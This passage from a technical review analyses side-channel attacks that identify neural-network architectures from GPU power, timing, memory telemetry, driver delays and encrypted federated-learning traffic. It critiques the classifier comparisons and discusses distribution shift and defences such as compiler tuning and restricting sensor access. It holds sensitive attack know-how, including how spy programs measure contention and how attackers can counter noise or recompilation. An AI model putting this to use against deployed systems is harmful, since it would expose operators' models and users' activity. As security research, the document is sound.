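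The 32 variants include the seven training networks. If the classifier recognised those seven 83% of the time, as in the ten-network test, its accuracy on the other 25 would be about 31%. A classifier that always answered "VGG" would score 28% on those 25. The result is very weak evidence that the classifier can recognise the family of a network it has not seen.

In the last test, the classifier trained on all 32 variants and had to identify the exact one. Its accuracy was 64.17%, compared with 3.1% for chance. Accuracy averaged 89% for the seven networks from the original list (counting SqueezeNet 1.0 as the original SqueezeNet) and 57% for the other 25. The classifier always recognised DenseNet-121, but it recognised DenseNet-169 only 32% of the time and DenseNet-201 only 33%.

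The networks that Arefin and Serwadda chose first are much easier to identify than their relatives, for no obvious architectural reason. The researchers may have recorded the original networks earlier, under slightly different conditions. The classifier could then use those conditions to rule out the 25 later recordings, leaving only seven candidates. This is a guess, because the study does not give the recording dates, but session effects would produce this sort of pattern.

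### Nearest neighbours and random forests on an accelerator

Lomet and colleagues provide a more precise comparison, although their classifiers identify the settings of an FPGA accelerator rather than the network it runs. They recorded the same five-layer network on eight versions of the accelerator, which combined four degrees of parallelism with numbers of 4 or 6 bits. They collected 800 traces per version and tested on 1,280 of the 6,400 traces. They also varied the classifier and the input separately:

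| Input | Nearest neighbours | Random forest | Time to classify one victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| tsfresh features, one trace | 90.91% | 95.72% | About 111 seconds |
| PCA, one trace | 91.84% | 96.70% | 0.34 to 0.42 seconds |
| PCA, average of four traces | 96.78% | 99.96% | 0.70 to 0.79 seconds |

The random forest added about 5 percentage points with either type of feature, while changing from tsfresh to PCA added about 1 point with either classifier. The main benefit of PCA was speed. Preparing the attack took less than 20 seconds with PCA on single traces and more than four hours with tsfresh.

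For an attacker using nearest neighbours, recording four traces instead of one helps about as much as switching to a random forest. Nearest neighbours reached 96.78% accuracy with four traces, and the random forest reached 96.70% with one.

Each accuracy in the table is an average over two tasks. For parallelism, nearest neighbours and the random forest were almost equal on single traces with PCA, at 98.0% and 99.7%. For the number format, nearest neighbours scored 85.7% and the forest 93.7%. By the formula above, the 95% interval for this 8-point gap is ±2.3 points. Almost all of this gap came from the four versions with the least parallelism, where nearest neighbours averaged 75.3% and the forest 90.8%. The traces of the less parallel versions formed less distinct clusters, which makes a distance-based method more likely to pick the wrong neighbours.

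Lomet and colleagues tuned both classifiers, trying up to 50 PCA components with different numbers of neighbours or different forest settings, which makes the comparison fairer than one that uses default settings for both. However, their published procedure is to record all the traces of one accelerator version before moving to the next, so differences between versions may again be confounded with differences between recording sessions. Subtracting each trace's mean would remove a constant shift in the sensor's readings but not a change in the amount of noise.

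### Encrypted traffic from federated learning

In federated learning, several devices train a shared network without pooling their data. Each device trains on its own data and sends the resulting weight changes to a server, which combines them and returns an updated network. Encryption hides the contents of these messages, but an observer can still see the size, direction and timing of the packets.

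Shuvo and Hossain (2025), in *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning*, used network traffic from federated learning to distinguish convolutional from recurrent networks. They simulated the server and its clients on one computer and captured traffic both with and without web browsing in the background. They summarized each capture with features such as the average packet size and the average time between packets. They trained on 16 captures and tested on 23.

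The random forest classified all 23 test captures correctly (100%). The SVM and XGBoost, which trains decision trees one after another as AdaBoost does, each made one mistake (95.65%). The forest therefore beat each of the others by only one capture, though Shuvo and Hossain take its result as a sign of robustness. The exact 95% confidence intervals for the true accuracy are 85% to 100% for the forest and 78% to 99.9% for the other two. If the forest and the SVM were equally accurate and differed on one capture, the forest would be the correct one half the time.

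The classifiers may also have recognised the training data rather than the architecture, because the convolutional networks all trained on images and the recurrent ones on a series of sunspot counts. The researchers did exclude the total duration of the traffic, because it depended on how long they had recorded.

Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues, in *FLARE*, repeated the attack over real Wi-Fi with three different client computers. They trained one random forest on statistics of the whole traffic flow and another on details of the packets. A second classifier then combined the two forests' probabilities. The researchers tried both logistic regression and XGBoost for this last step and reported the average F1 over five runs:

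| Task | Input | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional or other | Flow only | 0.963 | 0.971 |
| Convolutional or other | Packets only | 0.894 | 0.876 |
| Convolutional or other | Both | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Recurrent or other | Flow only | 0.945 | 0.946 |
| Recurrent or other | Packets only | 0.766 | 0.688 |
| Recurrent or other | Both | 0.980 | 0.980 |

Logistic regression and XGBoost tied when they received both inputs. However, each was combining only two numbers, which random forests had already computed from the traffic features. The tie therefore does not show that logistic regression would match XGBoost on the original features. Adding flow statistics to packet details improved F1 far more than changing the final classifier did.

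The repeated runs show how much the scores vary. For the recurrent networks, the five F1 scores with logistic regression had a standard deviation of 0.022, so the 95% confidence interval for their mean is ±0.027 (2.776 × 0.022/√5, where 2.776 is the t-value for five runs). With this much variation, a difference of 0.01 between two classifiers would be weak evidence that one is better.

The type of data is a problem here too, because all the recurrent networks trained on sequences, while the convolutional networks trained on the named image datasets. Network size is another possible confounder. A classifier might identify convolutional networks simply because most of them are larger than the recurrent networks in the test, and so send larger updates. *FLARE* estimates that each update takes 4 bytes per parameter, so ResNet-18, with about 11.5 million parameters, sends roughly 46 megabytes.

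### One classifier on different signals

Researchers can also keep the classifier fixed and compare signals. Attacks on GPUs can use several. According to the survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a 2018 attack called *Rendered Insecure* identified websites from a GPU's memory use or performance counters, and also inferred the timing of keystrokes. The same work also used a spy program on the victim's GPU to infer the structure of a neural network from how the spy and the victim's program shared the hardware.

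*TEXAS*, a master's thesis from Milan (Motta, 2026), develops two such spy programs for newer NVIDIA GPUs. One repeatedly reads from texture memory, which GPUs originally used for graphics, and measures how long each read takes. The other times copies from the GPU's main memory to a small memory inside each processing unit. These operations slow down when the victim's program competes for the same hardware. Neither program needs administrator rights. The two run in separate sessions to avoid disturbing each other, so the victim must run the same workload twice.

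The classifier was a BiLSTM that read 256 measurements at a time. On an RTX 4070, Motta first used it to distinguish four kinds of work: convolutional networks, transformers, recurrent networks and cryptocurrency mining. The weighted F1, which gives common classes more influence than rare ones, was about 0.93 with texture reads and 0.70 with memory copies. This gap of 0.23 between signals is much larger than the gaps between classifiers within either Lomet and colleagues' study or Arefin and Serwadda's, although the scores are not on the same scale.

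Combining the two signals gave an F1 of about 0.94, but this test added diffusion models as a fifth class. Because both the input and the classes changed, the result does not show how much the second signal helped. A test of texture reads alone on the same five classes would have shown this.

The combined classifier's F1 varied widely when it had to distinguish more similar networks:

| Task on the RTX 4070 | Classes | Weighted F1 |
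|---|---|---|
| GRU or LSTM, two recurrent designs | 2 | 0.96 |
| DenseNet or MobileNet | 2 | 0.93 |
| Transformer family | 4 | 0.89 |
| Gemma models | 5 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek and Qwen models | 4 | 0.74 |
| DenseNet-121, 169 or 201 | 3 | 0.63 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 or tiny-sd | 2 | 0.63 |

The two lowest scores are equal, but if the classes are balanced, the DenseNet score is further above chance. Random guessing would then give an F1 of about 0.33 for the three DenseNets and 0.50 for the two diffusion models.

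The same classifier design also gave different results on different GPUs after retraining. For the two diffusion models, F1 was 0.63 on the RTX 4070, 0.76 on the RTX 3050 and 0.81 on the RTX 5070. Because F1 varied by up to 0.18 between GPUs, a test on one GPU may not rank two classifiers reliably.

Motta's thesis uses the first 80% of each recording for training and the last 20% for validation, rather than splitting the windows at random, because neighbouring windows share 240 of their 256 values. Several of the reported scores come from the validation part. These may be optimistic, because that part belongs to the same recordings as the training data and training stops when the validation score is highest. However, Motta did no systematic tuning, so a better-tuned BiLSTM might score higher.

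Motta also trained the network to predict the number of convolution layers. On DenseNet-121, which has 120 convolution layers and was not in the training data, the average error was 27.9 layers. This is too imprecise to distinguish many models in the same family, but it indicates that the signals contain some information about depth.

### Which comparisons are still missing

The table lists studies that tested different classifiers on the same recordings. The results for Lomet and colleagues are for PCA on single traces.

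| Study | Channel | Classes | Traces | Training and test data | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arefin and Serwadda | GPU power | 10 networks | About 1,000 per image set | 70% and 30% | Logistic regression 69.4%, random forest 82.8% on random images |
| O'Brien Weiss and colleagues | Totals for GPU functions | 36 networks | 1,800 | 75% and 25% | Random forest 100%, logistic regression 99.1%, nearest neighbours 96.0%, AdaBoost 41.1% |
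| Lomet and colleagues | FPGA power | 8 accelerator versions | 6,400 | 80% and 20% | Nearest neighbours 91.8%, random forest 96.7% |
| Shuvo and Hossain | Network traffic | 2 types of network | 39 | 16 and 23 captures | Random forest 100%, SVM 95.7%, XGBoost 95.7% |
| Shuvo and colleagues | Wi-Fi traffic | 2 types of network | Not stated | Separate test set, five runs | Logistic regression and XGBoost both 0.992 and 0.980 (F1) |
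| Hu and colleagues | GPU timing and memory traffic | 7 layer types | Traces of 8,500 random networks for training and validation | Tested on other networks | Layer error rate of 0.18 to 0.5 for a perceptron, 0.065 to 0.104 for an LSTM |

The random forest came first in all four studies that compared it with another classifier. It is a sensible first choice for summary features, but the evidence is weaker than this record suggests. One lead rests on a single capture, and in *EZClone* the forest and logistic regression were less than 1 point apart because the task was so easy. The larger lead on GPU power may include a session effect. The accelerator study gives the best evidence, but it compared the forest with nearest neighbours, not with an SVM or a neural network.

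No study in the table compares a random forest or an SVM with a convolutional network or an LSTM, and none includes DTW, shapelets, an interval forest or ROCKET. *DeepTheft* compared a BiLSTM with a convolutional network on the same energy traces, but only for recovering layer sequences. *Whisper Leak* compared boosted trees with an LSTM and a transformer, but the task was to identify the topic of a conversation.

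The most useful missing comparison is between a random forest on summary features and a convolutional network on the full traces. If the forest did equally well, an attacker would not need to train a deep network. To measure how much the stretching in dynamic time warping (DTW) helps, a study could compare two nearest-neighbour classifiers on traces without a start signal, identical except that one uses DTW and the other uses a distance measure that does not stretch the traces.

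### How to make the comparison fair

To compare classifiers fairly, a researcher would record every network in several sessions and hold out whole sessions for testing. Suppose the researcher records 20 networks in six sessions on different days, with 50 traces of each network per session, or 6,000 traces in total. The networks run in a new random order each session, so that no network is always the first to run on a cold GPU. The researcher trains the classifiers on five sessions and tests them on the sixth, repeating this until each session has been held out once. If a trace takes ten seconds, the recording takes about 17 hours.

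Researchers could check separately for session effects by recording one network in ten sessions and training a classifier to identify the session. Accuracy well above chance (10%) would mean that the traces contain information about the recording conditions, and that a classifier could score higher on a random split by learning it.

The candidate architectures also need to be hard enough to tell apart. When several classifiers score close to 100%, as in *EZClone*, the test cannot rank them. It would help to include several members of each family, along with pairs such as a ResNet-50 and a version with two blocks moved to another stage. The comparison should also include a simple baseline rule based only on running time.

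Each classifier should get the same tuning effort, for example 50 settings chosen at random from a range suited to that method. The researcher would choose among them using only the training sessions, again holding out a whole session for validation. Fifty settings may be plenty for logistic regression but too few for an LSTM, so reporting how the best validation score changes with the number of settings tried is also useful. A random forest on tsfresh features and a convolutional network on raw traces differ in both classifier and input. Testing each classifier on more than one input, as Lomet and colleagues did, separates the two effects.

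Each classifier should also get the same number of traces, including any that a neural classifier uses to decide when to stop training. The ranking may depend on this number, since a random forest could be the most accurate with five traces per network and a convolutional network with 250. Testing at several sizes would show whether the ranking changes and help an attacker who can collect only a few traces choose a classifier.

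Random forests and neural networks also give slightly different results each time they are trained, so the researcher should repeat each run with different random seeds and average the results. Each of the six held-out sessions then gives one estimate of the gap between two classifiers. If one classifier leads by 4, 7, 2, 6, 5 and 6 points, its average lead is 5.0 points, with a 95% interval of about ±1.9 points. This interval reflects the variation between sessions, which an interval based on individual traces leaves out. It is still slightly too narrow because the six training sets overlap.

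Finally, the study should report the time and resources needed to record the traces, tune and train the classifier, and classify a victim's trace. An extra percentage point of accuracy may not justify days of training, and recording three more traces of the victim may improve accuracy more.

A public dataset would let other researchers add classifiers to the comparison without repeating the recordings. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) is an example to follow, with labelled time series from AI training jobs on a supercomputer and baseline results for several classification algorithms. A version for side-channel research would need traces of trained networks during inference, with the session and device recorded for every trace.

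## What happens when the victim differs from the training data

Even fair comparisons of classifiers usually test them on the attacker's own device, with networks that the attacker installed. The real victim may run a variant that the attacker never profiled, share its processor with other programs, or use different software. Machine-learning researchers use the term "distribution shift" for such differences between a classifier's training data and the data it later classifies.

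A difference between the victim and the training data can lower a classifier's accuracy without removing any information from the traces. Suppose network A draws 2.0 to 2.2 watts, network B draws 2.8 to 3.0 watts, and the classifier separates them at 2.5 watts. If a background program adds 0.6 watts, A's readings rise to between 2.6 and 2.8 watts, and the classifier labels every trace B. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, although the gap between the two networks' readings is unchanged. An attacker who retrained on traces with the same background program would get back to 100%. If accuracy in a study stays low even after the attacker retrains, the information is probably gone. If the attacker did not retrain, the information may still be there, and accuracy may be low only because the classifier was fitted to different conditions.

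### Eight families on a Jetson Nano

Patwari and colleagues tested one attack under several of these changes. The victim program, written in PyTorch and run on a Jetson Nano, loaded an image, loaded a network and its weights onto the GPU, and classified the image. The tegrastats tool recorded memory use, GPU load and the load of each CPU core about every 1.6 milliseconds while the program ran. The researchers locked the clocks at their maximum frequency and ran nothing else on the board.

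The researchers kept the middle 8 seconds of each trace, or about 5,000 readings per series, and rescaled each series to between 0 and 1. Rescaling removes the memory the operating system was already using, which varies from run to run. It also removes the total memory the network needs, so the classifier has to rely on the shape of the curve. They trained a separate time series forest of 200 trees on each series and combined the predictions.

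The data consisted of 3,200 traces, 400 for each of eight families: VGG, ResNet, DenseNet, SqueezeNet, ShuffleNet, Inception, MobileNet and AlexNet. The classifier was trained on 80% of the traces and tested on the remaining 640. Its accuracy was 99%, or about six errors, compared with 12.5% for chance. Accuracy was 98.3% with memory use alone, 94.2% with GPU load alone and 89.2% with CPU load alone.

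Accuracy was much lower with windows shorter than 3 seconds. At 1.5 seconds, the classifier labelled most ResNet traces as DenseNet and often confused the small networks MobileNet, SqueezeNet and ShuffleNet. The researchers chose an 8-second window based on test accuracy, but this can have inflated the result only slightly, because accuracy was stable from 7 seconds upwards.

Much of the memory curve probably comes from loading the network, since the program processes only one image. A security camera that loads its network once and then runs it for weeks would produce that part of the curve only when it starts. To use this classifier, the attacker would have to record then or make the camera restart.

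### Unseen variants

Patwari and colleagues next recorded 500 traces from eight networks that were not in the training set but belonged to five of its families. The classifier identified the right family for 87.2% of the traces using all the readings, and for 89.8% using only memory and CPU load. Always guessing the same one of the five families would score 20%. When the classifier got a DenseNet trace wrong, it usually labelled it as Inception, whose memory curve has a similar shape on this board.

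This is much better than the roughly 41% that Arefin and Serwadda reported for variants from GPU power. However, six of the eight unseen networks lie between two training networks in depth. For example, VGG-13 and VGG-16 lie between VGG-11 and VGG-19, which were both in the training set. A victim outside the range of the training networks may be harder to classify. DenseNet-161 is within that range in depth but has more weights than either training DenseNet, and the classifier missed DenseNets more often than any other family. The 87.2% is also a rough estimate because it comes from only eight unseen networks, however many traces each one contributed.

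### Background work and a different task

Patwari and colleagues then changed the conditions on the board without changing the trained classifier. In one set of tests, a second program repeatedly encrypted and decrypted random text with the AES cipher while the network ran. In another, they adapted the networks to CIFAR-10 by replacing the last layer and using 32 × 32 pixel images.

| Condition | Accuracy on known variants | Accuracy on unseen variants |
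|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 99% | 87.2% |
| Encryption of 10 MB | 86.4% | 69.6% |
| Encryption of 50 MB | 42.6% | 38.6% |
| Encryption of 100 MB | 16.9% | 21.4% |
| Networks adapted to CIFAR-10 | 71.7% | 82.4% |

When the encryption program's text was 100 MB, the classifier was hardly better than guessing. The program makes total memory use rise and fall by roughly the size of its text, and the rescaling makes this worse for small networks. If a network's own memory use rises by 200 MB, a swing of 10 MB moves the rescaled curve by about 0.05, but one of 100 MB moves it by up to 0.33. This fits the result that AlexNet and the VGGs, which have the largest weight files, were still recognisable at 50 MB.

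Patwari and colleagues consider the 100 MB case unrealistic because it would also slow the victim network badly on such a small board. They suggest that an attacker could detect the interference and discard the affected traces, or include similar traces in the training data. They tested neither idea, so the drop to 16.9% shows how fragile a classifier trained without background load is, but not whether encryption would hide the architecture from an attacker who expects it.

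The classifier got every AlexNet trace wrong, which substantially lowered its overall accuracy on CIFAR-10. InceptionV3 was missing because it cannot process such small images, which left seven families. If these were equally common, the classifier's average accuracy on the six other than AlexNet was about 84%. The unseen variants include no AlexNet, which explains why the classifier was more accurate on them than on the known variants.

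O'Brien Weiss and colleagues' random forest, which could use hundreds of GPU totals, made no errors after a similar change of dataset. The classifier on the Jetson Nano has only a few curves of memory use and processor load, so it has fewer other features to use when part of the signal changes.

### Other boards and another library

Patwari and colleagues repeated the attack on two faster boards, the Jetson Xavier NX and the Jetson TX2. They recorded new traces and trained a new classifier for each board, using 4.5-second windows because the programs finished sooner. With all the readings, accuracy on known variants was 98.5% on the NX and 98.9% on the TX2. Accuracy on unseen variants was 79.8% on the NX and 95.6% on the TX2.

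The most useful readings differed between the boards. For unseen variants on the NX, memory and GPU load together gave 86.6% accuracy, the figure the researchers emphasise. But this was the best of seven combinations on the test data, and an attacker could not know in advance which combination would do best. The 79.8% from all readings is a fairer estimate. On the TX2, GPU load alone gave only 60.6%.

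The researchers also trained a classifier on traces from TensorFlow instead of PyTorch, again on the Nano. It scored 99.1% on known variants and 94.0% on unseen ones. The task was easier because it covered four families instead of eight, as some networks were unavailable and others did not fit in the board's memory. The description lists DenseNet-201 among both the training networks and the unseen ones, so part of the unseen-variant test may not have been new to the classifier.

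These results show that the method works on other boards and with another library if the attacker records new training data, but not that a classifier trained on one board or library works on another. A classifier trained on the Nano could not accept traces from the NX without changes, because the NX had two active CPU cores in these tests and the Nano had four. An attacker would more often face the easier case of a second board of the same model, but the study reports no test of a classifier on a second Nano.

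### Language models under changed conditions

The networks in these tests all classify images. Two attacks on transformers, published in 2025 and 2026, include tests with background work or on a second machine.

*Energon*, which uses GPU power and temperature, repeated its tests on language models while a large matrix multiplication ran on the same GPU. Average accuracy in identifying the model's family was 89.25%, practically the same as without the extra work. Accuracy fell more on finer distinctions, from 100% to 92% between two sizes of Meta model and from 100% to 87% among four T5 models. These results do not match the abstract's claim that the attack identifies such details with 100% accuracy even in noisy conditions. With three or four programs running at once, accuracy fell only slightly further.

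*Energon*'s results may differ from the Jetson tests because power readings are more robust to background work than memory readings, or because its classifier had already trained on traces with background work. *Energon* does not state whether it had. If so, the result shows what an attacker can achieve after preparing for a busy GPU, whereas Patwari and colleagues tested an attacker who had not prepared.

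The victim's temperature trace can also differ from the training traces. The researchers let the GPU cool to 28°C before each recording, so every training trace shows it warming up over two minutes. They argue that an attacker would not need this step, because a real service runs the same model continuously. But that service's GPU would already be warm and its temperature trace nearly flat, so a classifier that had learned to recognise models by how fast the temperature rises could no longer do so. Patwari and colleagues left temperature out of their attack because heat from one run affects the readings of the next.

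*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) attacks language models on NVIDIA's GH200, a module that combines a CPU and a GPU. After the GPU has accessed a block of the CPU's memory 256 times, the system moves the block to the GPU's own memory. All customers on the module share the GPU driver, the software that handles these moves. The attacker's program keeps triggering moves of its own data and times each one. A move takes longer if the victim's program needs the driver at that moment to start work on the GPU or reserve memory. The attack needs no administrator rights and works across the partitions of NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature, which is supposed to isolate customers from one another.

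The researchers recorded 100 traces from each of 20 language models, including BART, Llama and Qwen3 models. Each trace lasted 48 seconds and contained about 120,000 measurements. On a single machine, F1 ranged from 91.9% for a random forest to 93.7% for LightGBM, compared with 5% for chance. The gap between the classifiers is small, given that scores varied by about one percentage point between cross-validation folds.

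They then trained a classifier on traces from one cloud provider's GH200 and tested it on traces from another's, which had a different driver and a different version of NVIDIA's CUDA software. It was 72% accurate without retraining. This is a much harder test than a random split on one machine because the classifier cannot benefit from recognising a recording session. The drop from about 94% to 72% is only a rough measure of the new machine's effect, because the second test also used another type of forest (Extra-Trees) and a set of 65 features that describe the burst of activity while a model loads.

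An attacker's accuracy might also be lower than 72%. The researchers standardised the features separately on each machine, using that machine's own averages, which on the second machine came from equal numbers of traces of all 20 models. An attacker watching one customer has traces from only one model. Standardising these with their own averages would set the average of every feature to zero, which removes most of what distinguishes the model. To get suitable averages, the attacker would need to run known models on the victim's machine, and could then also use those traces to retrain the classifier.

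The loading burst, like the memory curve on the Jetson boards, appears only when the victim starts its model. Other customers' programs are also likely to cause errors, because the same measurements also respond to ordinary CPU work. In a separate test, Nazaraliyev and colleagues used these measurements to distinguish 25 CPU benchmark programs with an F1 of up to 89%.

Identifying the model can help an attacker learn about its users. An attacker who knows which model is running can use the time until it shuts down to estimate how much text it processed. For the small model Gemma 3 1B, the researchers estimated the combined length of prompt and answer with an average error of 4.6 tokens (words or parts of words). They assumed that the model handled one prompt at a time.

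### Networks that a compiler has rearranged

A deep-learning compiler translates a network into code for a particular chip and rearranges the work to make it run faster. This can change the network's trace a great deal without changing its results. *TVM* (2018), the paper that introduced one widely used compiler, describes operator fusion, which combines several operations into a single GPU function without storing the intermediate results in memory. For example, a convolution, a batch normalisation and a ReLU can become one function.

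When a compiler fuses several layers into one GPU function, it removes information that DeepSniffer relies on to recover the layer sequence (Hu and colleagues). A fused ReLU no longer reads its input from memory, so the attacker cannot estimate the layer's size from that read. CTC also allows only one label per GPU function, even if the function contains three layers. To fix this, the attacker would have to retrain on compiled networks and add labels for combinations of layers.

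Trawicki, Hackett and colleagues (2023), in *Compilation as a Defense*, tested whether compilation could protect a network from DeepSniffer. They used TVM's tuning tool, which tries many implementations of each operation on the actual hardware and searches for the fastest. They measured DeepSniffer's success as fidelity, the similarity between the predicted and true architectures on a scale from 0 to 1. After 500 tuning trials, fidelity fell by 39.6% for DenseNet-121 (from 0.168 to 0.101) and by 43.3% for the object detector YOLOv4 (from 0.222 to 0.126).

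DeepSniffer had mostly failed before the tuning began, which is more striking than the reductions that followed, because Hu and colleagues had recovered similar image networks with few errors. One possible reason is that even the untuned networks were compiled with TVM. Another is that Hu and colleagues recorded their traces on a K40 GPU, while Trawicki and colleagues used the much newer A100. The experiment did not include an uncompiled network on the A100, so it cannot separate the two explanations. It shows that tuning makes a bad reconstruction worse, but not that compilation can defeat an attack that otherwise works well on the same machine.

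The study also included the language model RoBERTa, which DeepSniffer could not profile effectively, with or without tuning. Trawicki and colleagues attribute this to operations that DeepSniffer had not learned.

Trawicki and colleagues did not report a test with a retrained attacker. *Layer Sequence Extraction of Optimized DNNs Using Side-Channel Information Leaks* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack for networks that TVM has already fused. The first stage is a recurrent network with attention, which relates distant parts of a trace. It trains on GPU traces of compiled networks and learns which operations the compiler tends to combine, both within a layer and between layers. The second stage learns how these operations follow one another and predicts the layer sequence. Earlier methods did not converge when trained on such networks, and the attack solves this with a special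 encoding of the labels.

Sun and colleagues report that their attack outperforms earlier ones and works on both convolutional and recurrent networks. They also state that the earlier attacks fail on compiled networks, so outperforming them there is a weak test. Still, the result contradicts the idea that fusion erases the layer sequence. The compiler combines operations according to rules, and a classifier can learn the results of those rules from examples.

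The cache leaks similar information on CPUs. Mohammadi and colleagues describe DeepCache, an attack that uses Prime+Probe on compiled networks and needs neither a shared library nor the network's code. One neural network splits the cache trace into layers at sudden changes in its pattern. Another is trained to turn each piece into a list of numbers, so that similar layers get similar lists. The attacker looks up the closest match in a database of known layers. Mohammadi and colleagues say compiler optimisation helps the attack in one respect, because it introduces regular patterns.

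A defender could periodically recompile the network. Mindgard's *Compilation as defense* (2025), which summarizes the work by Trawicki and colleagues, one of whom is affiliated with the company, argues that this would force attackers to keep retraining their classifiers. Recompiling would certainly make old training data less useful, but attackers can run the same compiler, produce many versions of each candidate network and train on all of them, as they do with random networks. Whether the defender or the attacker would need more resources for this is an open question.

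Compilation can also create a new weakness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out that attackers can rebuild a network fully or partly by reverse-engineering the compiled program. If the network runs on a customer's own device, the customer may have that program and may not need a side channel.

### Defences and the information they remove

Defences against architecture identification remove the readings, hide the useful differences in them, or make different networks behave alike. The table lists the defences for which this section's studies give results or concrete proposals.

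| Defence | Information it targets | Measured effect | Cost | Did the attacker retrain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting tegrastats to administrators (Patwari and colleagues) | Memory, CPU and GPU readings | Not tested | Not measured | Not tested |
| Limiting GPU sensors to administrators (*Energon*) | Power and temperature | Not tested | Not measured | Not tested |
| Background memory use (Patwari and colleagues) | Shape of the memory curve | Accuracy fell from 99% to 16.9% | Slower inference, amount not given | No |
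| Compiler tuning (Trawicki and colleagues) | Familiar patterns of GPU functions | Fidelity fell by about 40% | 83 GPU-hours in total, but faster inference | No |
| Separate counters and drivers for each customer (Nazaraliyev and colleagues) | Delays caused by other customers | Not tested | Not measured | Not tested |

The simplest defence is to restrict access to the readings. An attack that depends on tegrastats fails if ordinary programs cannot run it. In response to the *Energon* disclosure, NVIDIA similarly advised operators to switch off these readings for sensitive uses such as MIG. However, customers then can no longer monitor their own work properly. *Energon* suggests a compromise that lets customers keep the figures for GPU utilisation and memory use. On a Jetson board, though, memory use alone identified the architecture family with 98.3% accuracy, so this compromise could leave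 attackers the most useful reading.

If one reading is removed, an attacker near the device can still use a probe, and any program can still measure its own speed, as Nazari and colleagues did on throttled processors. *PAGE404* relies on a similar measurement. Nazaraliyev and colleagues propose giving each MIG partition its own memory counters and isolating the driver's work for different customers. NVIDIA's existing software for separate drivers does not support the Arm processor in the GH200, and the researchers warn that the delays might reappear in the layer that manages those drivers. NVIDIA told them it does not consider the leak a security issue, because the information is coarse and customers who distrust each other do not share the link between CPU and GPU. The researchers reply that their attack does not require customers to share that link.

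Noise makes the readings less informative without removing them. The encryption program on the Jetson Nano had this effect, although Patwari and colleagues ran it to test robustness, not as a defence. An attacker can respond by training on noisy traces or by recording the victim several times and averaging the results. If the noise is independent between runs and the traces are aligned, averaging 16 recordings reduces the noise to a quarter. The defender would then need four times as much noise for the same protection, and on a small board even the original amount slows the network noticeably.

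A program with constant running time removes the clue that separates networks of different sizes, but it can be much slower. Giving Malan and colleagues' four versions of MobileNet-V1 the same running time on a Raspberry Pi 4 would make the fastest version take almost six times as long. The device could not sit idle for the extra time, because an attacker measuring power or frequency would see when the activity stopped. It would have to do useless work that looks like the real computation, which also uses energy.

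Changing the order of operations makes a sequence harder to read, but it gives no protection against a classifier that uses only totals. Reordering is also limited because most layers need the output of the previous one. A defender can shuffle parallel branches or the calculations within a layer, but cannot freely reorder the layers themselves. Adding operations whose results the network never uses, as Maia and colleagues did, changes both the totals and the sequence, but it slows inference.

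*Energon* proposes keeping several versions of a transformer that behave similarly and choosing one at random for each run. The defender could make them by pruning, which removes less important parts of a network, or by distillation, which trains a smaller network to imitate a larger one. Random selection would probably hide the exact version better than the architecture family. Xiang and colleagues' SVM often confused versions of a network with different shares of zero weights but seldom got the architecture wrong. However, the SVM had trained on the modified versions, so the result applies to an attacker who knows how the defender makes them.

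### When the right answer is "none of these"

The victim may also run a network from a family that is not in the attacker's training data. An open-world test includes networks that belong to no training class, for which the correct answer is "none of these". Patwari and colleagues leave such a test to future work, and their unseen variants all came from known families. *PAGE404* used the same 20 language models in training and testing, even when the machine changed.

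A classifier needs an additional rule before it can give this answer, and a high score does not always mean that the classification is correct. In the example with networks A and B, an unlisted network that draws 9 watts is far from both, but every tree in a random forest would classify it as B because it is above the threshold of 2.5 watts. A limit on the distance to the nearest training trace would reject it, because that trace is 6 watts away. No rule based on power alone could reject an unlisted network that draws 2.9 watts, because that reading is typical of B. The attacker would need a second feature to distinguish it from B.

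The attacker has to choose how strict to make the rule. A stricter rule rejects more unlisted networks but also more traces of listed ones, especially if background work has distorted them. The usefulness of the answers also depends on how common unlisted networks are. Suppose a classifier accepts 95% of traces from listed networks and rejects 80% of traces from unlisted ones. If half of all victims run an unlisted network, about 17% of the traces it accepts come from unlisted networks (0.10 / 0.575). If nine victims in ten do, the share is 65%. A single accuracy figure would not show this effect, so an open-world study should report separately how often the classifier rejects listed networks and how often it accepts unlisted ones.

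Researchers could run a first test of this kind without recording new traces. With the eight families on the Jetson Nano, they could train on seven, treat the eighth as unknown, and repeat until each family has been left out once. Leaving out the DenseNets would be interesting because the classifier mistook some unseen ones for Inception even with other DenseNets in the training data, and it might make the same mistake with none.
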